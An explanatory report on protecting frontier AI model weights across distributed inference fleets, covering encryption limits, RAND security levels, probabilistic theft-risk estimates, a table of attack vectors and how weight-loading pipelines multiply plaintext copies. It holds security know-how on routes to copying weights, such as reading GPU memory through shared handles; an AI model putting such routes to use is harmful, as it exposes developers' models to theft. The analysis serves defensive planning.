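# Securing model weights across globally distributed inference fleets

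## How a frontier model is served and where its weights sit

A frontier AI model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Its developer trains it, which takes weeks or months of computation, and then runs it to answer requests, which is called inference. Offering inference to customers is called serving the model. To serve millions of people, the developer has to place copies of the model on many machines around the world. Other companies own many of those machines, and anyone who takes one complete copy has the whole model.

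### Weights and their size

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training that the model multiplies its input by to produce its output. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organization RAND, focuses on weights because they condense nearly everything expensive about a model, including the computation, the training data and the improvements in method. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids these training costs. The thief still needs hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the order and layout of the calculations), which may be possible to infer from the weights. The thief can then use the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

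One trillion weights take up about 1 terabyte (TB) at one byte each, or 2 TB at two bytes each, a common choice where precision matters more. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts the largest models of its time at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. 1 TB is therefore a fair round figure for the size of their weights.

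RAND considers the large size of model weights an advantage for the defender, because a very large file is harder to copy unnoticed. A thousand-token answer (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) is about four kilobytes of text, so about 250 million such answers would add up to one terabyte. But size offers only modest protection, since a single portable drive can hold 1 TB and a network link of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data center, can transfer it in under 15 minutes.

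### Why the accelerators need readable weights

Encryption turns data into ciphertext, which only the holder of a key can turn back into plaintext. Data may need encryption at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, and in use, while a processor is computing with it. Encrypting data at rest and in transit is routine. RAND asks for at least a best effort at encrypting stored weights at the lowest of its five security levels. At the next level, it adds encryption in transit and a key management system, which holds the keys and controls who may use them.

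Data in use is harder to protect. An accelerator, the chip that does a model's calculations (a GPU, or a specialized chip such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium), multiplies the numbers that represent the user's text by the weights, layer after layer. With ordinary encryption, a weight's ciphertext has no usable relation to its value, so multiplying by the ciphertext produces noise. The chip therefore needs the unencrypted weights, and it needs them repeatedly because a language model writes one token at a time and reads weights from the accelerator's memory again for each one.

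Homomorphic encryption is the known exception because it permits arithmetic on ciphertext. Decrypting the result gives the answer that the plaintext calculation would have given. CKKS, the scheme researchers mostly use for language models, supports approximate addition and multiplication. Engineers must rewrite the model's other operations, such as exponentials and divisions, as polynomials or repeated rounds of simple arithmetic. Each multiplication also uses up part of a ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications, which the system must periodically restore with a slow operation called bootstrapping.

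Running a model on encrypted data is still very slow. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's Llama-3-8B, a small model with eight billion parameters, on an encrypted input of 128 tokens. One pass through the model took 366.4 seconds on a single Nvidia H100. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a different encrypted design for the same model and a private prompt of the same length. Processing the prompt, before generating any of the answer, took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, the same pass needs roughly two trillion operations, which an H100 finishes in well under a tenth of a second. If the encrypted processing time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a one-trillion-parameter model that used all its parameters for every token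 would need about 50 minutes on the eight chips.

Neither system would protect the weights anyway, because both encrypt the user's input instead. In Fan and colleagues' design, the server holds the weights in plaintext, and the threat model treats them as public. Hiding the weights too would turn most of the model's multiplications from plaintext-by-ciphertext into ciphertext-by-ciphertext, each of which needs an extra, computationally intensive step called a key switch. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not mature enough for AI inference. The newer timings are much better than earlier ones but give no reason to revise that judgment for frontier models. Defenders therefore concentrate on controlling who and what can read the memory that holds the plaintext, for example with trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas designed to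 be unreadable even by the machine's own operating system.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user in Madrid types a question into a chat application. The application sends it over an encrypted connection to the service's public interface, or API, where software checks the account and its usage limits. A router then chooses a region, a group of data centers in one area that the operator runs as a unit, and sends the question to a running copy of the model there that has spare capacity. The router may choose the machine that handled the user's previous message, which may still have intermediate results from the conversation in memory.

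The request arrives at a host, a single server with ordinary processors (CPUs) and several accelerators. The CPUs split the text into tokens and send them to the accelerators over an internal link. The accelerators run the tokens through the model to produce the next token, add it to the text, and repeat until the answer is complete. The words travel back along the same route, usually as they are generated. None of these steps requires any weights to leave the host.

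Routing can fail like any other part of the system. The trade publication InfoQ (2025) reported that a routing error at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour of August 31, 2025. In an overlapping incident, a wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted the output of several models. Anthropic attributed the degraded answers solely to infrastructure bugs, so a model can give bad answers even when nothing is wrong with its weights.

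The serving software loads a model's weights onto the host long before a user's request arrives. It copies them from files in storage to the host's main memory, and from there to the memory of the accelerators. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a proposal for disguising the layout of weights in accelerator memory, describes how this is usually done. The software loads the weights once, when the service starts, and leaves them in place, unmodified and in plaintext, for as long as the service runs. The weights may therefore stay in accelerator memory for weeks, although each request takes only seconds or minutes.

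A separate set of administrative systems, called the control plane, starts, stops and configures hosts and grants access to them. Its commands can duplicate or reconfigure the machines that hold the weights, even though users' questions do not pass through it.

### Replicas, hosts, regions and the fleet

A replica is one complete running copy of a model, and it may occupy part of a host, a whole host or several hosts. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving language models. Its *Parallelism and Scaling* recommends using one GPU if the model fits on it, several GPUs in one host if it does not, and several hosts if one host is too small. vLLM (2025) describes two ways of dividing the model. Tensor parallelism splits each layer among the GPUs in a host. Pipeline parallelism gives each host a run of consecutive layers, and each host passes its intermediate results to the next.

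An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so Llama-3-8B, which takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight, fits on one chip. A replica of the illustrative 1 TB model would span at least two hosts with eight H100s each, because each host has 640 GB in total. The same model would fit on one host whose eight accelerators have 192 GB each, about 1.5 TB in all, with space for the working data of users' conversations.

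A thief can steal the whole model from a single host if a replica fits on it. If the replica spans two hosts, each holds only part of the model, so the thief must also reach the second host or its counterpart in another replica that the operator has split the same way.

A region contains many hosts and usually many replicas. The serving fleet is every host, in any region, that runs a developer's models for users, whoever owns the host. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's account of faults in 2025, describes Claude as reaching users through Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Claude runs on Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, and Anthropic says it uses all three for capacity and geographic spread. A protection built into one maker's chips therefore covers only part of the fleet.

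### How a serving fleet differs from a training cluster

Many intuitions about guarding AI models come from the training cluster, where one organization closely manages a large group of similar machines at one or a few sites. The weights there change continually, so a copy taken in the middle of a run is unfinished. Outsiders don't need to send the cluster anything.

A serving fleet differs in each of these respects. Jain and colleagues point out that inference has to spread across rented accelerators, shared data centers and distant locations, where the developer controls its software but the cloud company controls the servers and the links between them. The model is finished and its files can stay unchanged for months, so an intruder who can read only a little at a time can still assemble a complete copy. Strangers send the fleet input all day. The fleet also has to stay online, which RAND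 singles out as a constraint on how far a developer can isolate a commercial model.

The difference between training and serving is one of degree. Developers also rent training clusters, and a training run saves copies of the weights that are worth stealing. But a developer can lock down a training site with restrictions that would make a public service unworkable.

### The three parties

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe hosted inference as an arrangement between three parties that would prefer not to have to trust one another. The model owner, usually the developer, wants to keep the weights and architecture from the other two. The user wants to keep their questions and the answers from the owner and the operator, since these may contain medical records or trade secrets. The infrastructure operator, which runs the hosts, wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot read the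 weights or the conversations.

A system can protect either the user's data or the weights without protecting the other, as the homomorphic experiments do. Each needs its own design because user data and weights take different paths. This report is about protecting the weights, and it discusses user privacy only where the same mechanism protects both.

A model's owner, operator and user are not always separate organizations. Google owns its Gemini models and also runs data centers that serve them, so it is both owner and operator. When the operator is a separate company, it may rent out bare machines on which the developer builds its own service, or it may sell inference under its own name, as Amazon does with Bedrock. When a model is installed on a customer's own premises, the customer is both user and operator. This case is awkward because the owner has to keep the weights secret from the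 organization that houses the machines.

### Attackers and security levels

How much protection the weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level for each, SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research know-how, reproduces the attacker definitions and labels the security levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5. The figures in the table are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

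| Attacker category | People, time and budget | Starting position | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Own attack tools, no access | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have far less | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders already have access | SL3 |
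| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

The levels are cumulative and cautiously worded. A system at SL3, for example, "can likely thwart" the attackers in its row. RAND compiled the measures for each level from the literature and from interviews with about thirty experts, and it does not offer them as a standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

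RAND also separates five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal use by the developer, public serving through an API, and installation on another organization's premises. Securing one environment to a given level does not protect the weights to that level if a less secure copy exists in another. The environments differ most at SL5, where RAND would keep weights on a network with no outside connection, "except for production use". In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet attainable and called for more research on how to serve a model to the public at that level. A draft SL5 standard has since begun to address this problem.

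## How the risk of theft grows with machines, operators and staff

The size and makeup of a serving fleet determine how many chances an attacker gets to steal the weights. The attacker needs only one copy, so the relevant risk is the chance of at least one theft anywhere in the fleet.

### Counting hosts

If each host has the same small probability p of having its weights stolen in a given year, and thefts from different hosts are independent, then one host avoids theft that year with probability 1 − p. All n hosts avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

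With p at 0.01%, a fleet of 100 hosts has a 1% chance of a theft. At 1,000 hosts the chance is 9.5%, and at 10,000 it is about 63%. While the risk is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of hosts, then levels off as it approaches 100%.

This calculation assumes that every host holds a complete model. If each replica spans two hosts, then in a fleet of 10,000, 5,000 hosts hold each half of the model. The chance of a theft from at least one host is 39% for each group, and the chance of thefts from both groups is about 15%. That figure is slightly too high because it includes cases in which two unconnected thieves each steal half a model.

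### Why hosts fail together

This model's weak point is that it assumes hosts fail independently. An operator with 10,000 machines installs the same system image (a prepared copy of the operating system and other software) on all of them, gives them similar credentials and manages them through one control plane. An attacker who finds a flaw in the image can use it against every host running that image. Such a flaw can last for years. RAND cites earlier research that found a median of five years between an exploit developer finding an unknown flaw and an outsider finding it. An attacker who captures the control plane may be able to attack the hosts without such a flaw.

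Several well-known breaches followed this pattern. In the Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook service, the intruders obtained one cryptographic key, forged login tokens with it and entered the accounts of dozens of organizations. In 2022, the Lapsus$ group entered Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of Okta's vendors and from there reached 366 companies. RAND lists both among its examples of supply chain attacks.

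A better unit to count is the administrative domain, a group of machines that share administrators, credentials and control systems. If a fleet has 20 domains and each has a 1% chance of compromise in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Each host's risk is now 1%, a hundred times higher than before, yet the risk for the whole fleet is lower because hosts in the same domain are compromised together, and losing all 500 copies in a domain is hardly worse for secrecy than losing one.

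In a real fleet, some failures affect a whole domain and others affect a single host, such as a machine that missed an update. If c is the yearly risk for each of d domains and h is the extra risk for each of n hosts, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − c)ᵈ(1 − h)ⁿ.

| What fails | Inputs | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Single hosts | 10,000 hosts at 0.01% | 63% |
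| Single hosts | 20,000 hosts at 0.01% | 86% |
| Whole domains | 20 domains at 1% | 18% |
| Both | 20 domains at 1%, 10,000 hosts at 0.001% | 26% |
| Both | 20 domains at 1%, 20,000 hosts at 0.001% | 33% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has published measured values for them. The closest available figures are scores from 1 to 5 that RAND compiled from expert opinion. Each score is an estimate of how likely a single operation using a given method is to succeed against an average technology company with basic defenses, not the yearly risk for a host or a domain. Domains are also not fully independent, because the developer's own staff and release systems may reach all of them. The model is more useful for comparing changes to the fleet than for predicting a theft.

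### Which additions matter most

Adding another identical host to an existing data center adds the least risk. It runs the same software under the same administrators, so it offers an intruder little that the existing hosts don't. With the inputs in the fourth row of the table, one more domain adds as much risk as 1,000 more hosts.

A new region brings another building, local technicians, new network links and usually another stored copy of the weights, along with any caches on the way to the hosts. It is only partly a new domain if the operator manages it through the same control plane as its other regions. The risk also depends on the country. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to secure where intelligence services have a history of operating against organizations in their own country. On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers broke into data centers across the country.

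Developers have reasons to run models at many sites despite the risk of theft. Customers in regulated industries often need to keep data in a particular country or region, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Power supplies and building permits also limit where data centers can go. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expects these constraints to push many AI data centers outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable. Serving a model from fewer sites would reduce the exposure but increase latency and reduce availability.

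Each new hardware platform adds its own drivers, firmware and supporting software, all close to the plaintext weights. A flaw in one maker's driver usually won't expose another maker's chips, so each platform adds another possible route to the weights. LeftoverLocals, a GPU flaw disclosed in January 2024, let a malicious program read other programs' data from GPU memory, possibly including weights.

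A new infrastructure operator usually adds the most risk because it brings most of these changes at once. It has its own administrators, login system, control plane, suppliers and buildings, and often its own chips. It may also have other customers on the same network or hardware, and Jain and colleagues point out that the developer cannot audit them. Some operators are also riskier than others. Adding one operator with a 5% yearly risk to the 20 domains raises the total from 18% to 22%, about as much as adding five ordinary domains.

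People with access need to be counted separately. If each has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or letting someone else do so, 20 people add a 2% annual risk, 100 add 9.5% and 1,000 add 63%. This assumes that each person's risk is independent, which is more reasonable for people than for hosts, though one recruiter may approach several colleagues. These figures are illustrative too, but the headcounts of 20 and 100 come from RAND's measures for SL3, which allow at most 20 people to copy the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them through an interface that limits how much data comes out.

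The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how few people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Part of the disagreement may come from treating everyone with access as an equal risk. A person who can only send text to a model poses much less risk than one who can copy its files, so narrower interfaces can reduce the risk without taking away anyone's access entirely. The count must also include the operators' employees, such as the engineers who keep the fleet running at night.

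### Who runs the machines

Anthropic's Claude models show how these additions accumulate. They run on Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and Anthropic (2026) said in April that it also trains them on all three. In another announcement that month, the company said it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips for training and serving, and that a new agreement with Amazon would expand inference in Asia and Europe.

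In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, to answer requests from Claude's paying subscribers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). SpaceX had acquired the site earlier that year along with xAI, which develops the competing Grok models. Claude's weights must therefore be in plaintext in a competitor's accelerators. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell who administers the hosts or what SpaceX's staff can access.

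The two models also give very different estimates for Colossus 1. At eight GPUs per host, the site would have about 27,500 hosts. If all of them served Claude and each had an independent 0.01% annual risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft a year at that site alone would be 94%. If the site were instead counted as one more domain with a 1% annual risk, it would raise the risk for a 20-domain fleet from 18% to 19%.

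OpenAI also depends on several operators. It built its service on Microsoft's cloud. In November 2025 it announced an agreement with Amazon for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs, partly to serve ChatGPT. Google, which serves Gemini from its own data centers with its own TPUs, needs outside operators less than either company.

Anthropic now offers Claude through Microsoft's Foundry as well as Bedrock and Vertex AI, but these listings don't establish where the weights are. A cloud company that sells access to a model may run it on its own hosts or pass requests to hosts that the developer controls elsewhere. The Trainium and Colossus announcements are better evidence, because a chip must hold at least part of a model's weights to serve it.

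### The 38 attack vectors

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of gaining access to weights, in nine categories. Most have real-world precedents, though often against systems other than AI models. RAND does not sort them by how the risk from each grows with a fleet, so the last column of the table is an inference from RAND's descriptions.

| Category | Attack vectors | What makes the exposure grow |
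|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Flaws with an available patch; known flaws without a full patch; individual unknown flaws; access to unknown flaws at scale | Hosts, for missed patches; software variety, for the rest |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Social engineering; password cracking; exposed credentials; expanding existing access | Staff and automated accounts |
| Undermining access control (4) | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; code flaws; stolen secrets behind a protocol | Operators with separate access systems |
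| Bypassing the main defenses (3) | Wrong settings; less secure extra copies; less secure ways to log in | Copies, hosts, regions and operators |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Flaws in machine learning software; sabotage of its supply chain; prompts that trigger code; model extraction; model distillation | Platforms, for the first three; little or no growth for extraction and distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Crossing an air gap; side channels; eavesdropping and wiretaps | Sites, network links and neighbors on shared hardware |
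| Physical access (7) | Direct access to systems; planted devices; access to devices elsewhere; defeating entry controls; breaking hardware protection; armed break-in; military takeover | Sites and countries; staff devices |
| Supply chain (3) | Services and equipment; outside code; vendors with access | Operators, platforms and suppliers |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; planted job candidates; leverage over the organization; access that its leaders approve | Staff and operators |

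Only a few of these vectors grow with the number of identical hosts. Missed patches are the clearest case. RAND's measures for SL3 include installing critical security updates on production systems within seven days. If 99.9% of 10,000 hosts meet that deadline, ten are still exposed, and an attacker can search for them automatically. Configuration errors can accumulate in the same way.

Extra copies of the weights are especially dangerous in a large fleet because the security team may not know they exist. Attackers took Uber's user data from database backups in a less secure environment outside production. RAND warns that spending on one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, so excellent patching won't prevent theft by a technician who has been bribed.

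Extraction and distillation work through the model's public interface, so a fleet of 10,000 hosts would be about as exposed to them as a single host. In extraction, the attacker tries to calculate weights from the model's answers. Researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models this way, but RAND's experts disagreed about how hard it would be to extract a whole model, with answers ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. In distillation, the attacker trains another model to imitate the answers and ends up with a substitute rather than the original weights.

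A larger fleet also gives highly capable attackers more places to use methods that other attackers cannot use. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for leading state operations. Side channels, which reveal information through power use, radio emissions or timing, are normally too slow to leak a whole model, but they can reveal a short decryption key, which may be enough to open a stolen file.

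### What a stolen copy is worth

A developer cannot cancel stolen weights as it could a stolen password. The thief's copy works without contacting the developer, can be duplicated exactly, and still works after the developer closes the breach or deletes the original. In 2024, RAND estimated the computing cost of running a GPT-4-class model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief with suitable hardware could use the weights cheaply. Compression can also reduce the amount of data a thief has to move.

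Because a theft is permanent, the risk accumulates from year to year. A fleet with a steady 18% yearly risk has about a 45% chance of at least one theft over three years. Retiring a model and deleting its copies prevents new thefts but does not undo earlier ones.

How much value a stolen model loses when a newer one is released depends on what the thief wants it for. The loss is greatest for a thief who wants to sell a competing service, if customers can buy something better. It is smaller for one who wants help with cyberattacks or weapons, because the stolen model is still as capable as it was when it was taken. Its value for that purpose falls mainly when defenses improve or equally capable models become freely available. The thief can also continue training the stolen model, or study it for weaknesses that its successor may share.

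### The public record

As of October 2026, no developer has publicly confirmed that an intruder stole the complete weights of a proprietary frontier model. However, in 2024 RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cited a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both cases are reasons to count every organization that receives the weights when estimating the risk of theft, however few machines it has.

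The lack of confirmed break-ins allows a rough check on the exposure model. Suppose five developers each ran a large fleet for three years, or 15 developer-years in total. If the risk of theft were 63% per developer-year, the chance of no theft in all 15 would be about one in three million. At 18%, it would be about one in twenty. Taken at face value, the record rules out the first estimate and suggests that even the second is rather high.

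But the record is probably incomplete. According to RAND, most intrusions by highly capable groups go undiscovered for years, and many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of never became public. Companies can also keep quiet about the breaches they find. IAPS reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government. Most AI companies had no duty to report such incidents when IAPS examined the issue.

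## How weights are copied from storage to serving machines

A finished model passes through several stages of storage and memory before it can answer a request. Each stage creates another copy, which stays until something removes it, so one host can hold the same weights on disk, in main memory and in accelerator memory at once. Frontier developers publish little about their pipelines, so most of the detail comes from chip makers, smaller AI companies and researchers working with openly downloadable models.

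### From the final checkpoint to regional storage

During training, software regularly saves the weights to a set of files called a checkpoint. The developer keeps the final checkpoint as the master copy for as long as it may need the model again. A popular file format is safetensors, which *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes as a readable header followed by the weights. The header lists the name, shape and position of every tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix). A thief who copies an unencrypted file therefore also learns much of the model's architecture.

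Engineers usually have to convert the master copy before it can run. They often quantize the weights, which means storing each one with fewer bits, such as one byte instead of two. They also divide the weights among the accelerators and arrange them in the order that a particular chip reads them. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this work once, in advance. The software loads the checkpoint into the serving program and writes out a ready-made part for each accelerator. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, an 805 GB checkpoint became four parts of 217 GB each. The total grew to 868 GB partly because each part repeats some weights that all four accelerators need.

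The conversion software must read the whole model in plaintext, even if each serving host will hold only part of it. A developer that serves a model on three kinds of chip needs at least three converted versions besides the master. It can delete a converted version when it stops using the chip it was made for, because it can make another from the master.

Next, the developer registers the files in a model store, a central storage service with a catalog of versions. Automated deployment systems can then fetch the weights without anyone handling the files. RAND recommends a central inventory of production models with access controls, and regular backups of the weights in secure locations. Backups protect against accidental loss, but each one is another complete copy that normally remains when someone deletes the original.

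The store then sends a copy of the weights to each region so that hosts there don't have to download them across an ocean. If another company runs the region, the copy may be kept in that company's storage. Cloud storage commonly encrypts files on disk but decrypts them automatically for any account with permission to read them. The company's administrators may therefore be able to read the weights unless the developer has separately encrypted them with keys the company does not control.

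### From regional storage to the accelerators

A host may save the files on a local disk so it can restart without downloading them again, or a cluster (a group of hosts on one fast network) may share a disk cache. The loading software then reads the files into main memory and copies them to the accelerators.

These intermediate copies can remain after they are no longer needed. *Booting Fast and Slow* (Sinitambirivoutin, Goubet and Manevich, 2026) describes the fleet at H Company, an AI agent developer. The fleet originally copied weights from Amazon's S3 storage into a file area in main memory and then loaded them onto the GPUs, which left a full extra copy in main memory.

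Newer loaders can skip some of these stages. NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* describes distribution software that streams weights from storage to the GPU through a small, reusable buffer in main memory, without saving the checkpoint on the local disk. On suitable hardware, the software can also read weights from a local disk straight into GPU memory. Both shortcuts are meant to speed up loading, but they also leave fewer plaintext copies to protect.

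The table shows a typical arrangement.

| Copy | Form | Who can read it | Usual lifetime | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | Plaintext to authorized readers | Some training staff, storage administrators, conversion software | As long as the developer keeps the model | Deliberate deletion, including of backups |
| Converted version | Plaintext during conversion | Conversion software and release engineers | While that chip type serves the model | Deletion after retirement on that chip |
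| Model store and regional storage | Plaintext to authorized readers, unless separately encrypted | Deployment systems, storage administrators, possibly the operator | While the region serves the model, plus a rollback period | Deletion of current files, old versions and backups |
| Disk cache | Often plaintext to host software | Host administrators; anyone who takes an unencrypted disk | Days to months, through restarts | Cache cleanup, overwriting or destruction of the disk |
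| Host memory | Plaintext | Host administrators and privileged software | Seconds, or as long as the host runs | Overwriting after release, or loss of power |
| Accelerator memory | Plaintext | The serving program, privileged software, authorized peers | Often weeks | Overwriting after unloading, or loss of power |

Caching has a large effect on the number of copies of the weights. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 hosts in ten regions, each host runs one complete replica, and the fleet uses three chip types, with one type per region. The model store holds four versions and regional storage holds ten copies. If every host keeps the weights on disk, in main memory and in accelerator memory, the fleet has 3,014 copies. With streaming loaders that leave nothing on disk or in main memory, it has 1,014. The three copies on a host have the same administrators, but the disk copy remains after the host loses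 power, and a technician can carry it out of the building.

### Central downloads and peer-to-peer distribution

The simplest way to copy weights to a fleet is for every host to download them from storage, but this moves the same data many times. In NVIDIA's example, ten replicas each fetch the 806 GiB DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pulling roughly 8 TiB in total into the cluster. With a shared cache, one machine downloads the files and the other replicas read them from the cache.

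H Company found similar waste inside a single host. Each of eight GPU processes read the entire 400 GB model from storage and kept only its own eighth, so the host transferred 3.2 TB. The fix was to have each process download a different eighth and pass pieces to the others over the links between GPUs.

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a link that carries 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) takes 80 seconds to transfer it. A single source with one such link would take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, to send a terabyte to each of 1,000 hosts one after another. Sending to all of them at once would take just as long, because each host would get a thousandth of the link's capacity.

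In peer-to-peer distribution, hosts that already have the weights send them to hosts that don't. The number of sources doubles with each 80-second round, so one source becomes 2ᵏ after k rounds. Ten rounds take 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, and produce 1,024 copies, enough for the original source and all 1,000 hosts. This assumes that every host can send at full speed and that the network can carry hundreds of simultaneous transfers.

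Passing the file along a chain of hosts can be faster still. The source divides the file into C chunks, and each host passes a chunk to the next host while receiving the following one. If one chunk takes t seconds to cross a link, the last of N hosts has the whole file after (C + N − 1) × t seconds. With 4,000 chunks of 250 megabytes, t is 0.02 seconds and 1,000 hosts finish in about 100 seconds, but one slow or broken link delays every host after it.

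The 22-hour figure exaggerates the weakness of central storage, because large storage services have many servers and links. *60x Faster Cold Starts* (Farias and Sammons, 2026) reports optimized download speeds from cloud storage of 2 to 10 Gbit/s per worker at Runway, which makes video-generation models. If storage could deliver 10 Gbit/s to all 1,000 hosts at once, they would also finish in about 13 minutes. At 2 Gbit/s, they would need 67 minutes. Links between Runway's GPU hosts carry 200 to 400 Gbit/s, so copying from a peer is much faster even when storage keeps up with demand.

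### Measured load times

Reported load times are hard to compare because timing starts at a different point for each system. The table gives results from three engineering teams.

| Source | Task | Earlier method | New method | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinitambirivoutin and colleagues | 409 GB Qwen3.5 model, from S3 to eight GPUs | 9.9 minutes | 3.4 minutes | Loading weights |
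| NVIDIA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from a running replica to eight GPUs | 8 minutes | 1 minute 44 seconds | Whole start-up |
| Zhu and colleagues (FlashBoot) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from main memory to four GPUs | 45.8 seconds | 2.1 seconds | Loading weights |
| Zhu and colleagues (FlashBoot) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from one running replica to eight new ones | About 87 seconds (estimate) | 0.32 seconds | Connecting and copying |

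FlashBoot's sub-second result depends on a specialized rack in which 72 GPUs share a very fast network. The 2.1-second figure also excludes the initial disk read of about 60 seconds, which a background program performs while the serving software starts. The comparison of distribution methods is more informative. When eight new replicas all read from one source, each received about 105 gigabytes per second. When they passed the weights along in a chain, each received about 715 gigabytes per second. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that all eight copies were identical to the original.

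H Company's first peer-to-peer transfers ran at 1.8 Gbit/s because an incompatible software library made the system fall back to slower, ordinary networking without reporting an error. After Sinitambirivoutin and colleagues fixed the problem, four GPUs each received a 62 GB part of a model in about 1.4 seconds.

### When every host is a source

When every serving host downloads weights directly from central storage, no host needs to send them, so the operator can block large outgoing transfers from hosts, and the storage service can log every download. Peer-to-peer distribution removes both advantages. Hosts must be able to send weights to each other, and transfers of hundreds of gigabytes between them become normal, which makes a theft harder to spot.

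It also requires the operator to permit many more paths between machines. Central distribution to 1,000 hosts requires 1,000 paths, one from storage to each host. If any host may copy from any other, the operator must permit another 999,000. NVIDIA's software adds each replica to the pool of sources as soon as it finishes loading, so a thief could request the weights from more places as the deployment grows.

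In FlashBoot, a source host exports a 64-byte handle to the GPU memory that holds its weights. Another host uses the handle to read that memory directly, and the source host plays no part in authorizing the read. A separate service, IMEX, controls access, and all participants must run under the same user account. An intruder who took over that account on one host and obtained the handles could probably read the weights from other hosts in the rack. At the measured speed, copying a 217 GB part of the weights takes about 0.3 seconds. The size of the weights, which RAND counts as an advantage for the defender, therefore offers little protection inside such a rack. It still helps at the edge of the data center, where connections are slower and the operator can limit them.

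Dividing the fleet into smaller groups reduces the exposure with little loss of speed. If the operator splits 1,000 hosts into ten groups of 100 and forbids copying between groups, the number of permitted paths between hosts falls from 999,000 to 99,000. Each group needs its own download from storage, but seven rounds of doubling are then enough to reach every host, so the fleet finishes in just over nine minutes if each group's storage has a 100 Gbit/s link. The operator can restrict copying further by letting a host fetch a model's weights only during the few minutes after the scheduler assigns it that model.

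The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets a much stricter boundary. It confines each Weight Enclave, an isolated network segment for the most sensitive weights, to a single facility. Any transfer above the enclave's outbound bandwidth limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Hosts inside an enclave could still copy weights from one another, but a new facility could not load its weights over the network at these speeds.

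Some serving designs also need weight transfers after start-up. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only a few of many specialized blocks of weights. *DWDP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) spreads these blocks across several GPUs, and each GPU fetches the ones it lacks while it answers requests. An operator who uses this design cannot close the paths between those GPUs once the model has loaded.

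### Cold starts and spare copies

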